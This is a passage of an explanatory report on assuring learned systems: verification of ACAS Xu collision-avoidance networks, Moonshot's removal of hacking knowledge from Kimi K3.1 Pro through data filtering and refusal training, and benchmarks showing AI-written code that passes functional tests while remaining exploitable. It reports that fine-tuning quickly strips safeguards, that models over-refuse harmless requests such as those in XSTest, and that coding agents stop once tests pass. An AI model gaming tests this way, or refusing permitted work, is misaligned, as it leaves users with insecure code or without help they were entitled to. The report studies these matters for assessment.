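The second step is to turn the network into constraints. Reluplex represents each hidden node by two variables, *b* for the weighted sum coming in and *f* for the value going out. The sums are linear equations. The rule *f* = max(0, *b*) means that either *b* ≥ 0 and *f* = *b*, or *b* ≤ 0 and *f* = 0. Reluplex then adds the limits on the inputs and the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than the other four scores, which is the opposite of the property being checked. Any values that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample, an encounter in which the network can output "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is flying straight at the plane.

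The third step is to search for such a counterexample. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves the linear part, but 300 nodes with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try. Reluplex therefore lets nodes break the max rule at first and repairs them as it goes, trying both cases for a node only if repeated repairs fail. It also computes the range of values each node can take. If a node's incoming sum must lie between 2 and 5 throughout the region, only the first case is possible. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting about 10% of the nodes into cases, these ranges often determined the case for all the others.

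If the search finds a solution, the property is false. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is true for the whole region, including the points between the table's entries. Reluplex found no counterexample to the third property in any of the 42 networks it checked. The checks took 7.8 hours, about 11 minutes per network.

### What verifiers could prove in 2017 and can prove now

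The other properties gave mixed results in 2017:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time for the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. For the same kind of intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 | 23 hours |
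| 3. No all-clear for an intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. No all-clear for an intruder ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | |
| 8. With large vertical separation and previous advice of weak left, the advice is weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
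| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Suitable advice in four specific regions | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |

The researchers responded differently to the two false properties. The counterexample to the eighth property confirmed a difference between the network and the table that simulations had already shown, and they planned to retrain the network. Verification could not determine whether the failures of the second property were acceptable. The researchers decided they were, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. This preference may be sensible, since it keeps the advice from switching back and forth, but it can also cause unnecessary turns.

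Verifiers are now much faster. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports proofs of the first, third and fourth properties on every network they apply to, including the four on which Reluplex timed out. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that gives verification programs 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), includes a typical problem that six programs solved in between 1.4 and 18 seconds.

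The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for no answer, and deducts 150 points for a wrong one. Answering therefore raises a program's expected score only if the answer is more than about 94% likely to be right.

Verification is fast on the ACAS Xu networks, but it may not work for all networks. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, and verification can become exponentially harder as the number of nodes grows. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

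### Where a proof can mislead

A proof covers only the property as written, and the third property guarantees less than it seems to. At the speeds it specifies, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time. The proof rules out an all-clear at the last moment, but the aircraft's safety depends on the advice it received much earlier.

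Checking each piece of advice separately can also miss a series of individually reasonable turns that may end in a collision, because each turn changes the geometry of the encounter and so changes the next piece of advice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification research had concentrated on single outputs. When they analysed whole encounters, with the networks steering the aircraft, they found the system unsafe. Their result applies to the early prototype, but it is a good reason not to treat a list of proved properties as a proof of safety.

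A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two scores are almost equal, that difference can change the advice. A network that has been proven to satisfy a property could therefore still violate it when running on the aircraft's processor.

The verifier also rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. They had to trade assurance for speed, much as the networks' designers traded it for lower memory use.

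Rounding has also made it hard to judge the competition. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits slightly, so one program could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly and ran each one on a fixed version of the software. If a counterexample's output misses by no more than 0.0001, they now put it in a separate category that earns points but cannot overturn another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on how the computer does the calculation.

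One practical remedy is to prove a stronger property, in which the wrong advice is rejected by a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes another, which is to round the inputs before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can run it on all of them. This restores much of the table's checkability, but it treats slightly different encounters as the same.

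### Keeping part of the table as a guard

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and add a runtime guard. Pagetti (2023) outlines a hybrid design for ACAS Xu that uses networks to reduce 4 GB of tables to 3 MB and falls back on the tables where the networks approximate them poorly.

The designers divide the possible encounters into small boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box, they try to prove that the network only gives advice that the table gives at one of the corners. A fast, approximate verifier handles the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact ones take two to three days on the rest. The aircraft carries the networks, a list of the boxes where the proof failed, and the table's advice for those boxes. During flight, a simple check finds the current box and uses the table's advice if the box is on the list, or the network's if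 it isn't.

This approach is stronger than proving ten selected properties because the whole table serves as the specification. The networks also need less than 3 MB of the 120 MB that the 2018 researchers considered acceptable, which leaves plenty of room for pieces of the table.

The guard may still need more space than that. For the original networks, the list of failed boxes takes just under 1 MB, but the designers calculated this for a single pair of aircraft speeds. The table's grid has 12 values for each speed, which gives 11 ranges per speed and 121 combinations. Each box would also need more numbers to describe it, so if the same share of boxes failed in every combination, the list would grow to roughly 200 MB. The designers argue that their chosen speeds are usually the worst case, so the actual size may be much lower. Boniol and colleagues also note that keeping fragments of the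 table offsets some of the space saved and makes the system more complicated.

Some of the guard's interventions are unnecessary. If the network gives bad advice in even one corner of a box, the whole box fails and the table takes over everywhere in it. This does little harm in ACAS Xu, because the table's advice is what the designers originally wanted, although the aircraft loses any improvement the network had made. Unnecessary interventions matter much more when the guard's response is itself dangerous, as with hard braking in traffic.

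A guard can also fail. It relies on the same sensors as the network, so a wrong distance can lead it to the wrong box. If the verifier wrongly approves a box, the aircraft has no fallback there. The guard also reproduces any bad advice in the table, and the table did not prevent every near-collision in the simulations either.

Boniol and colleagues compress the table without changing its advice, so they don't need a guard. They use binary decision diagrams, which represent a table as a series of yes-or-no questions and store repeated patterns only once. One diagram represents a table of nearly 90 million encounters using fewer than 500,000 nodes, and a computer can check its properties exactly.

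This may be the best of the three options for a system that needs only the final advice. The diagrams copy the table's advice exactly but leave out its scores. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu uses these scores to allow for uncertain positions and to combine advice about several intruders, so a system that replaces the table with the diagrams needs another way to do both.

### Aviation rules at the end of 2026

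Aviation authorities approve software on evidence that it meets its requirements, and this evidence is difficult to produce when a component's behaviour comes from training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

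EASA (2026) expects evidence that a learned component performs its intended function within a defined range of conditions, including robustness tests, monitoring after approval and evidence about the training data. The effort should match the risk and how heavily the system relies on the component. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, as the Tempe crash illustrates.

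The rules would treat a neural-network version of ACAS Xu differently depending on who acts on its advice. If a remote pilot decides whether to turn, the system assists a person and seems to fit the first proposal. If the aircraft turns by itself, the system probably belongs to EASA's highest level, advanced automation with little or no human intervention. EASA extended its guidance to that level only in June 2026, in a proposed new edition of its concept paper.

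Engineers are also waiting for a technical standard for aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee to write it. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and example uses to follow in June 2027.

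## Removing dangerous knowledge in training: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The hybrid version of ACAS Xu keeps part of the old table on board to overrule the network. A company that gives its model away cannot rely on such a safeguard, because whoever downloads the model decides what software runs with it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI therefore tried to limit its large language model Kimi K3.1 Pro by changing how it was trained.

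Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks before it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own hacking test, while a version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The 90.5% figure is unusual because only the developer can test a version it decided not to release.

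### Why Moonshot acted in training

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Once the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, other people can run it on their own machines without these controls, and the company cannot recall the copies. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November.

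A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in its weights, but users can remove it by fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of chosen examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the model from learning a dangerous skill at all.

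*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

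The removal did not cover the first stage of training, called pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so anything K3 had already learned about hacking was still there. Starting again would have meant retraining a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. Even experiments with pretraining data are expensive, slow and prone to error, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

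Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

### What the hacking scores measure

Each task in Moonshot's test concerns a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker, with the software's usual protections turned on.

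| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages, all four of which exactly match a test of 21 tasks. A test of 42 or 63 tasks, or a much larger one, would also fit. If there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance. Solving 17 of 21 is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 60% to 92%.

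If the scores are accurate, the removal undid only about a sixth of the model's progress. The score would have risen by 57 points over K3 without the removal, which lowered it by 9.5. Either the model learned most of what exploitation requires from general coding practice, or the filter missed a lot of relevant material. The first explanation is plausible because writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, debugging and working out how a program uses memory, all of which a coding model practises constantly.

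An attacker isn't limited to three attempts, and more attempts might also make up for the lost skill. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, an 81% success rate within three attempts would mean a 43% chance of success on each. A fourth attempt would raise the total to 89% and a fifth to 94%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Independent tests roughly support this claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three practice networks built for simulated attacks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic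 released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

However, a limit defined by other companies' models rises whenever one of those companies releases a stronger model. Using such a limit also means treating a skill as equally dangerous in closed and open models, although only a closed model's developer can monitor how people use the model. Kimi K3 had already outperformed the most capable open-weight model of June 2026 on a different exploit test, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

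### Defenders and businesses lose the skill too

Security teams also write exploits, to find out whether a flaw is serious or a repair works. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations inspect their software, including old systems that get little attention. By that argument, the 9.5 points are a loss to defenders as well as an obstacle to attackers. A single score combines both effects, so it can't show which is larger.

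The effect of removing hacking knowledge depends on who uses the model and how hard they try to restore that knowledge. A determined attacker can gather hacking material and fine-tune the model on it, but a small company checking its old code or an unskilled attacker probably won't. Defenders often need only to find and repair a flaw, which may depend less on the removed material than writing an exploit does. Moonshot's test measures complete exploits, so it cannot show whether the removal hinders attackers more than defenders.

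Businesses that build on a model inherit its training choices. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some lower-level work. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. These Kimi models predate the removal, but their use shows how far a training choice can spread. A programmer who asks a product built on K3.1 Pro to look for vulnerabilities may be shown fewer of them, with no sign that the model was deliberately made worse at finding them.

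The choice can also spread through data. *Position* (2026), a paper about the misuse of alignment methods for censorship, warns that anyone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

### Filtering the data from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of removing dangerous material before training. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two different terms from a blocklist, which included words such as "pathogen". A small learned classifier could then select which of the flagged documents to discard.

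The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about one in twelve. When the researchers compared the two approaches in the final phase of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of the documents and the classifier rejected 4.96%, so nearly half of the documents the strict filter discarded were harmless according to the classifier. The researchers deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. The threshold of two blocked words therefore affects how much ordinary biology stays in the training data.

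The researchers measured the result with harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the original test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

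They found no overall loss in performance outside biology, in tests covering 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. This is good evidence that filtering can take little computing power and leave the model as useful to most users. Biologists are the most likely to lose something, and these results don't show whether they do.

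The filtered models also resisted tampering. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related text, they still contained less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could train for longer. Good training material may be harder to get than computing time, since the test and its associated datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

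Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. An attacker or a legitimate biologist with the right documents can therefore get around the filter.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce the loss of harmless knowledge when dangerous knowledge is removed. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. A document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole of a biology article that contains a few sentences about treating patients, while their filter hides only the medical tokens.

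Each model had 521 million parameters and was trained on data from which filters had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At every setting, filtering tokens preserved more biology knowledge than filtering documents when both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge.

The method also worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities.

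Because people want help with medicine, the experiment also shows what users lose when filtering succeeds. The filtered model answered common health questions correctly a tenth as often. A filter that removed hacking knowledge this thoroughly would presumably do similar damage to the model's answers to a security team's questions.

Knowledge of hacking may be harder to separate from useful knowledge than knowledge of biological threats is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Exploitation uses some specialised facts, but much of it is ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to retain.

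One alternative is to concentrate the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model during training and delete that part before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer then has two models and can offer the complete one to trusted users. Defenders would keep access to the knowledge, but the developer would have to decide whom to trust.

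### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. This training may make the model worse at other tasks, or make it refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Huang, Hu and colleagues found the first tradeoff in their 2025 paper *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned models that reason through problems in writing, using examples of safe answers. The models became safer but got worse at mathematics and science questions. Examples of immediate refusals made the models safest but reduced their reasoning ability the most. Examples with reasoning before the safe answer reduced it less but left more harmful answers. The models had learned to reason before they learned to be safe, so a different order or mixture of training might reduce the loss.

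O'Brien and colleagues found a much smaller loss of ability with circuit breaking, another kind of safety training. It scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text while preserving its processing of harmless text. Its effect on general ability was minor, about the same as that of filtering. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tested small models on fairly short questions, which would not reveal damage to long chains of reasoning.

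Circuit breaking was also fragile. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, so a business could undo circuit breaking by accident.

Röttger and colleagues measured the second drawback in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original instructions, refused more than a third of them outright. Current models may do much better, but a test made only of harmful requests would still not detect refusals of harmless ones.

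Filtering could in theory make refusals worse, since a model may need to know something about a danger to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. But Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

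O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the filter removes. Toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents. This explanation fits the results, but they offer it as speculation. It also doesn't clearly predict the result for hacking, which combines facts with a general skill.

### The older dispute over accuracy and robustness

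Image recognition researchers had a similar argument years earlier. Training a classifier to withstand tiny, deliberate changes to a picture made it less accurate on unaltered pictures. In 2018, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this tradeoff can be unavoidable.

Their proof uses a classifier with one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time in this example, and many weak clues that are almost always right when combined. An attacker can shift each weak clue just enough to make it point the wrong way, but cannot change the strong one.

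In 1,000 cases, a classifier that is 99% accurate makes at most 10 errors. The strong clue is wrong in 50 cases, so the classifier must follow the weak clues in at least 40 of those, or 80%. When the attacker reverses the weak clues, the same conflict appears in the 950 cases where the strong clue is right. The classifier again follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 190 of the 1,000 cases right, or 19%. A classifier that used only the strong clue would be 95% accurate with or without the attack.

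If the strong clue is right with probability *p*, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of *δ* has an accuracy under attack of at most *δp*/(1 − *p*).

The proof applies to data with this structure, and later researchers questioned whether real pictures have it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found in 2020 that pictures of different classes in common datasets differ by much more than attackers were allowed to change them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist, even if current training methods fail to find it. Carmon and colleagues had shown in 2019 that adding unlabelled pictures to the training set raised robustness more than 5 percentage points above the best earlier results.

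So part of the apparent law came from the limits of the methods and data at the time. The same may be true of removing hacking skill, or of training a model to resist prompt injection. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce how much harmless text their filter discards. But nobody has shown that attack and defence skills in software are as easy to separate as pictures of cats and trucks.

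### What a buyer would need to see

A buyer cannot measure this tradeoff from the released model alone, because that requires comparing it with a version trained without the filter. Moonshot published such a comparison for exploits, but the coding scores it promotes compare K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 and with competitors. On Moonshot's test of long programming tasks, for example, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%. The improvement reflects all the extra training and could hide a loss caused by the filter.

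The missing figures are both versions' scores on legitimate work: finding flaws without exploiting them, repairing them, reviewing old code and ordinary programming. If the removal lowered the share of flaws the model repairs correctly from 80% to 79%, most buyers would accept that in return for a 9.5-point drop in exploit skill. If the share fell to 70%, defenders would lose about as much as attackers, and a security company might reasonably choose another model.

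A buyer also needs the number of tasks and attempts, since a difference of two tasks out of 21 means little. Refusal rates on harmless security questions would show whether later safety training had further reduced the model's usefulness. The developer could also report how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the lost skill, which the researchers on protein models set out to measure, to help buyers judge how long the protection lasts.

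Such reporting was rare when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025. Several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed or how they had judged the result. Keeping the removed documents secret can be justified, since publishing them would give attackers the harmful material in one place. O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs but published their code, models and the percentage of documents they had filtered out.

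## AI-written code that passes its tests but is not secure

The coding scores that Moonshot and its competitors advertise measure how often a model's programs work. A program can work for its users and still let an attacker read their data or take over the server.

Reinforcement learning often scores a coding model only by whether its programs pass tests, so two programs that pass the same tests earn the same score, even if only one is open to attack. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, suspect that this is why current models write secure code mainly as a side effect of writing good code, and rarely because they have anticipated an attack.

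Developers also judge models by testing whether their code works. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs tests on the repair. The best system in the original study solved 1.96% of the problems and a later one solved 78.4%, according to *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to May 2026. The two systems ran under different conditions, but the improvement is very large. Because the tests check whether the code works, the higher score is not evidence that the repairs are secure.

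### An upload routine with a missing check

Suppose a developer asks a model for a routine that lets website visitors upload pictures. It should accept files of up to 5 MB, save each one in a folder called "uploads" under the name the visitor gave it, and return a link. The model's code passes three tests: it saves a small picture intact, refuses a 6 MB picture, and returns a link that opens the right file.

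Then an attacker uploads a file named "../settings.txt". Two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so the routine saves the file outside the uploads folder and overwrites the site's settings. The code also needed to check that the file would end up inside the uploads folder. The developer didn't ask for that check, and no test failed because the tests only covered the kinds of file names ordinary visitors use.

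A functional test checks that a program does the right thing with a particular input. A secure program must also never do certain things with any input, including input that an attacker designs to break it. Developers can write tests for this too, but they have to think of the attack first.

The upload routine can be made secure without losing functionality, but a careless repair would break it. If the routine refused every name containing a dot, it would stop the attack but also reject "cat.png". *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a real case. A model had to write code to store values, such as a visitor's preferred languages, in the header of a web response. An attacker could add a line break to the value and insert their own header lines. When the researchers gave the model descriptions of possible weaknesses, its code blocked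 line breaks but also accepted only one language, so it rejected an ordinary list of languages. Four of the model's five attempts failed in this way.

### How often working code is open to attack

Researchers began measuring the security of AI-written code years before coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. A 2021 study that Wu and colleagues cite found flaws in about 40% of the security-relevant code that an early assistant suggested. Later benchmarks run functional tests and attacks on each program to count how many work and also resist the attacks.

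*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application from a description. Attacks written by experts succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on work closer to everyday programming. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting the result with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, uses features from real Python projects that a programmer first wrote with a security flaw and later repaired. The researchers went back to the version before the repair, deleted the feature and asked an agent to write it again. They then used the projects' own tests, revised where necessary, to check whether the feature worked and whether the new code had the old flaw. The revised benchmark has 186 tasks.

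LSCBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers seven programming languages. The researchers took 150 real flaws and deleted the code around each one at three scales: a function, a whole file, or much of the project. An AI agent rewrote the code from a specification that did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and attacked the running program. To confirm that the security tests depended on what a program did, the researchers pasted the correct repair into the flawed code as comments, which a computer ignores, and kept only tasks where the code still failed those tests.

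| Benchmark and model | Programs that work | Work and pass the security tests | Share of working programs that fail the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | 45.7% | 21.2% | 54% |
| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| SusVibes tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
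| CWEval, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 81.2% | 4% |

The GPT-4o figures come from *MACGen* (2026), a paper about a method for securing generated code. The SusVibes results for Fable 5.1 and Astra come from the security company Endor Labs, which sells a tool for this problem. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, and Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, left out tasks with unreasonably strict security tests and told the agents to follow good security practice. These results are therefore only roughly comparable with those for Claude Sonnet 4. (The second article gives Fable 5.1's joint score as 36.9%.)

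Models have become more capable and write more secure code, but most of the working programs they write for these larger projects still fail the security tests. The best model on LSCBench, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that passed both the functional and the security tests on 25.1% of tasks. *SecureVibeBench* (2026), which uses C and C++ projects, reports a similar best result of 23.8%.

CWEval, the benchmark Al Mamun and Uddin used, gives a much better result. Its programs are about ten lines long, so the dangerous step is often most of the task. The tasks have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Short exercises are therefore a poor guide to how secure a model's code will be in a large project.

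The security of AI-written code depends more on the kind of flaw than on the amount of code. On LSCBench, working code was at least as likely to be secure when agents rewrote much of a project as when they filled in a function. The six models avoided memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, in 34.3% of attempts, but kept private information from leaking in only 0.7%. A careful programmer checks the limits of a memory block without being asked, but which data to keep private depends on a policy that the request doesn't state.

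In one attempt, Kimi K3 wrote code that looked convincing but was insecure. The model rebuilt a feature that imports data from an archive, wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a mistake they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a standard file reader that lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. Two other models used the safe version of the same reader and passed every test, so in this case the code could be made secure without losing functionality.

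### Why function and security need a joint score

Separate scores for functionality and security don't show how many programs are both working and secure. Suppose a model's programs work on 60 of 100 tasks and pass the security tests on 60. The joint score, the share of programs that do both, could be anywhere from 20%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if they are the same tasks. In general, with a functional score *F* and a security score *S*, the joint score lies between *F* + *S* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *F* and *S*. Wu and colleagues point out that a program that does nothing passes every security test, so a model can get a higher security score by writing programs that don't work.

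Lin and colleagues also warn against averaging the two scores, because a good result on one can hide a very bad result on the other. A model that scores 90% on function and 10% on security would have the same average as one that scores 50% on both.

Models that produce working code equally often can differ widely in how often that code is secure. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the coding agent Cursor produced working code on 84.9% of tasks whether it used GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The code was also secure on 24.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 11.2% with Opus 4.6.

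But a joint score also makes an unstated judgment, that a program that doesn't work is as bad as one that an attacker can exploit. A developer usually notices a broken program quickly and asks for another, while an exploitable one may run for years. It is more useful to report three shares: programs that work and resist the attacks, programs that work but don't resist them, and programs that don't work.

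### What happens when the user asks for security

Telling a model to write secure code often reduces the share of programs that work. The three shares show what the user gets in return:

| Benchmark and model | Instruction about security | Works and passes | Works but fails the security tests | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, GPT-4o | None | 21.2% | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| | Guidance by a method called SecGuide | 8.2% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
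| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 | General reminder | 11.8% | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| | Identify the likely flaws first | 14.5% | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| | The type of flaw to avoid | 15.1% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 24.7% | 64.4% | 10.9% |
| | One-sentence reminder | 46.2% | 41.4% | 12.4% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 18.0% | 55.6% | 26.4% |
| | One-sentence reminder | 19.1% | 51.3% | 29.6% |
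| 48 CWEval tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | None | 86.7% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| | Request for secure code | 87.9% | 0.9% | 11.2% |

Security guidance eliminated most of GPT-4o's exploitable programs on BaxBench, but so few of its programs worked that its joint score for functionality and security fell by more than half. The *BaxBench* paper likewise found that telling models which flaws to avoid generally lowered the share of programs that worked.

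On SusVibes, the instruction to identify likely flaws first raised the joint score by 2.7 points, or about 5 of the 186 tasks, but reduced the number of working programs by 7 points, or 13 tasks. That looks like a poor tradeoff if judged by the joint score, but the number of exploitable programs also fell, from about 84 to 66. A bank may gladly accept 13 more broken programs for that reduction, though someone writing a script that only they will use probably wouldn't.

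The agent was not good at identifying the flaws either. It chose about seven types for each task, although most tasks involved only one, and it still often missed the right one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent gets better at defending against the risk but can concentrate so much on security that it neglects requirements and unusual cases.

Newer models lose less. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for an implementation that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol this nearly doubled the joint score, and working programs fell by only 1.5 points. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each, and slightly more of their programs worked than before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing and lost 3.2 points of function. (Several of the researchers work for the team that makes Qwen, and Qwen3.8-Max also helped write the tests and specifications.)

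A single sentence in the prompt is therefore an easy protection to add for most of these models, though nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs still failed the security tests with it. The large gain is also a little worrying, because the model already had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it without the prompt.

Better methods can improve function and security together. Al Mamun and Uddin's system generates a functional test and a security test before any code exists. It accepts a repair only if the code passes a test it previously failed and still passes every test it previously passed. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this raised the joint score on CWEval from 81.2% to 92.1% and increased the number of programs that worked. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents that write insecure code tend to stop once the functional tests pass, and that training agents to plan and test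 for security improved both function and security. Much of the apparent tradeoff thus comes from crude instructions and training, although a model will sometimes block something the user wanted when the security policy is unstated.

### What a passing score leaves out

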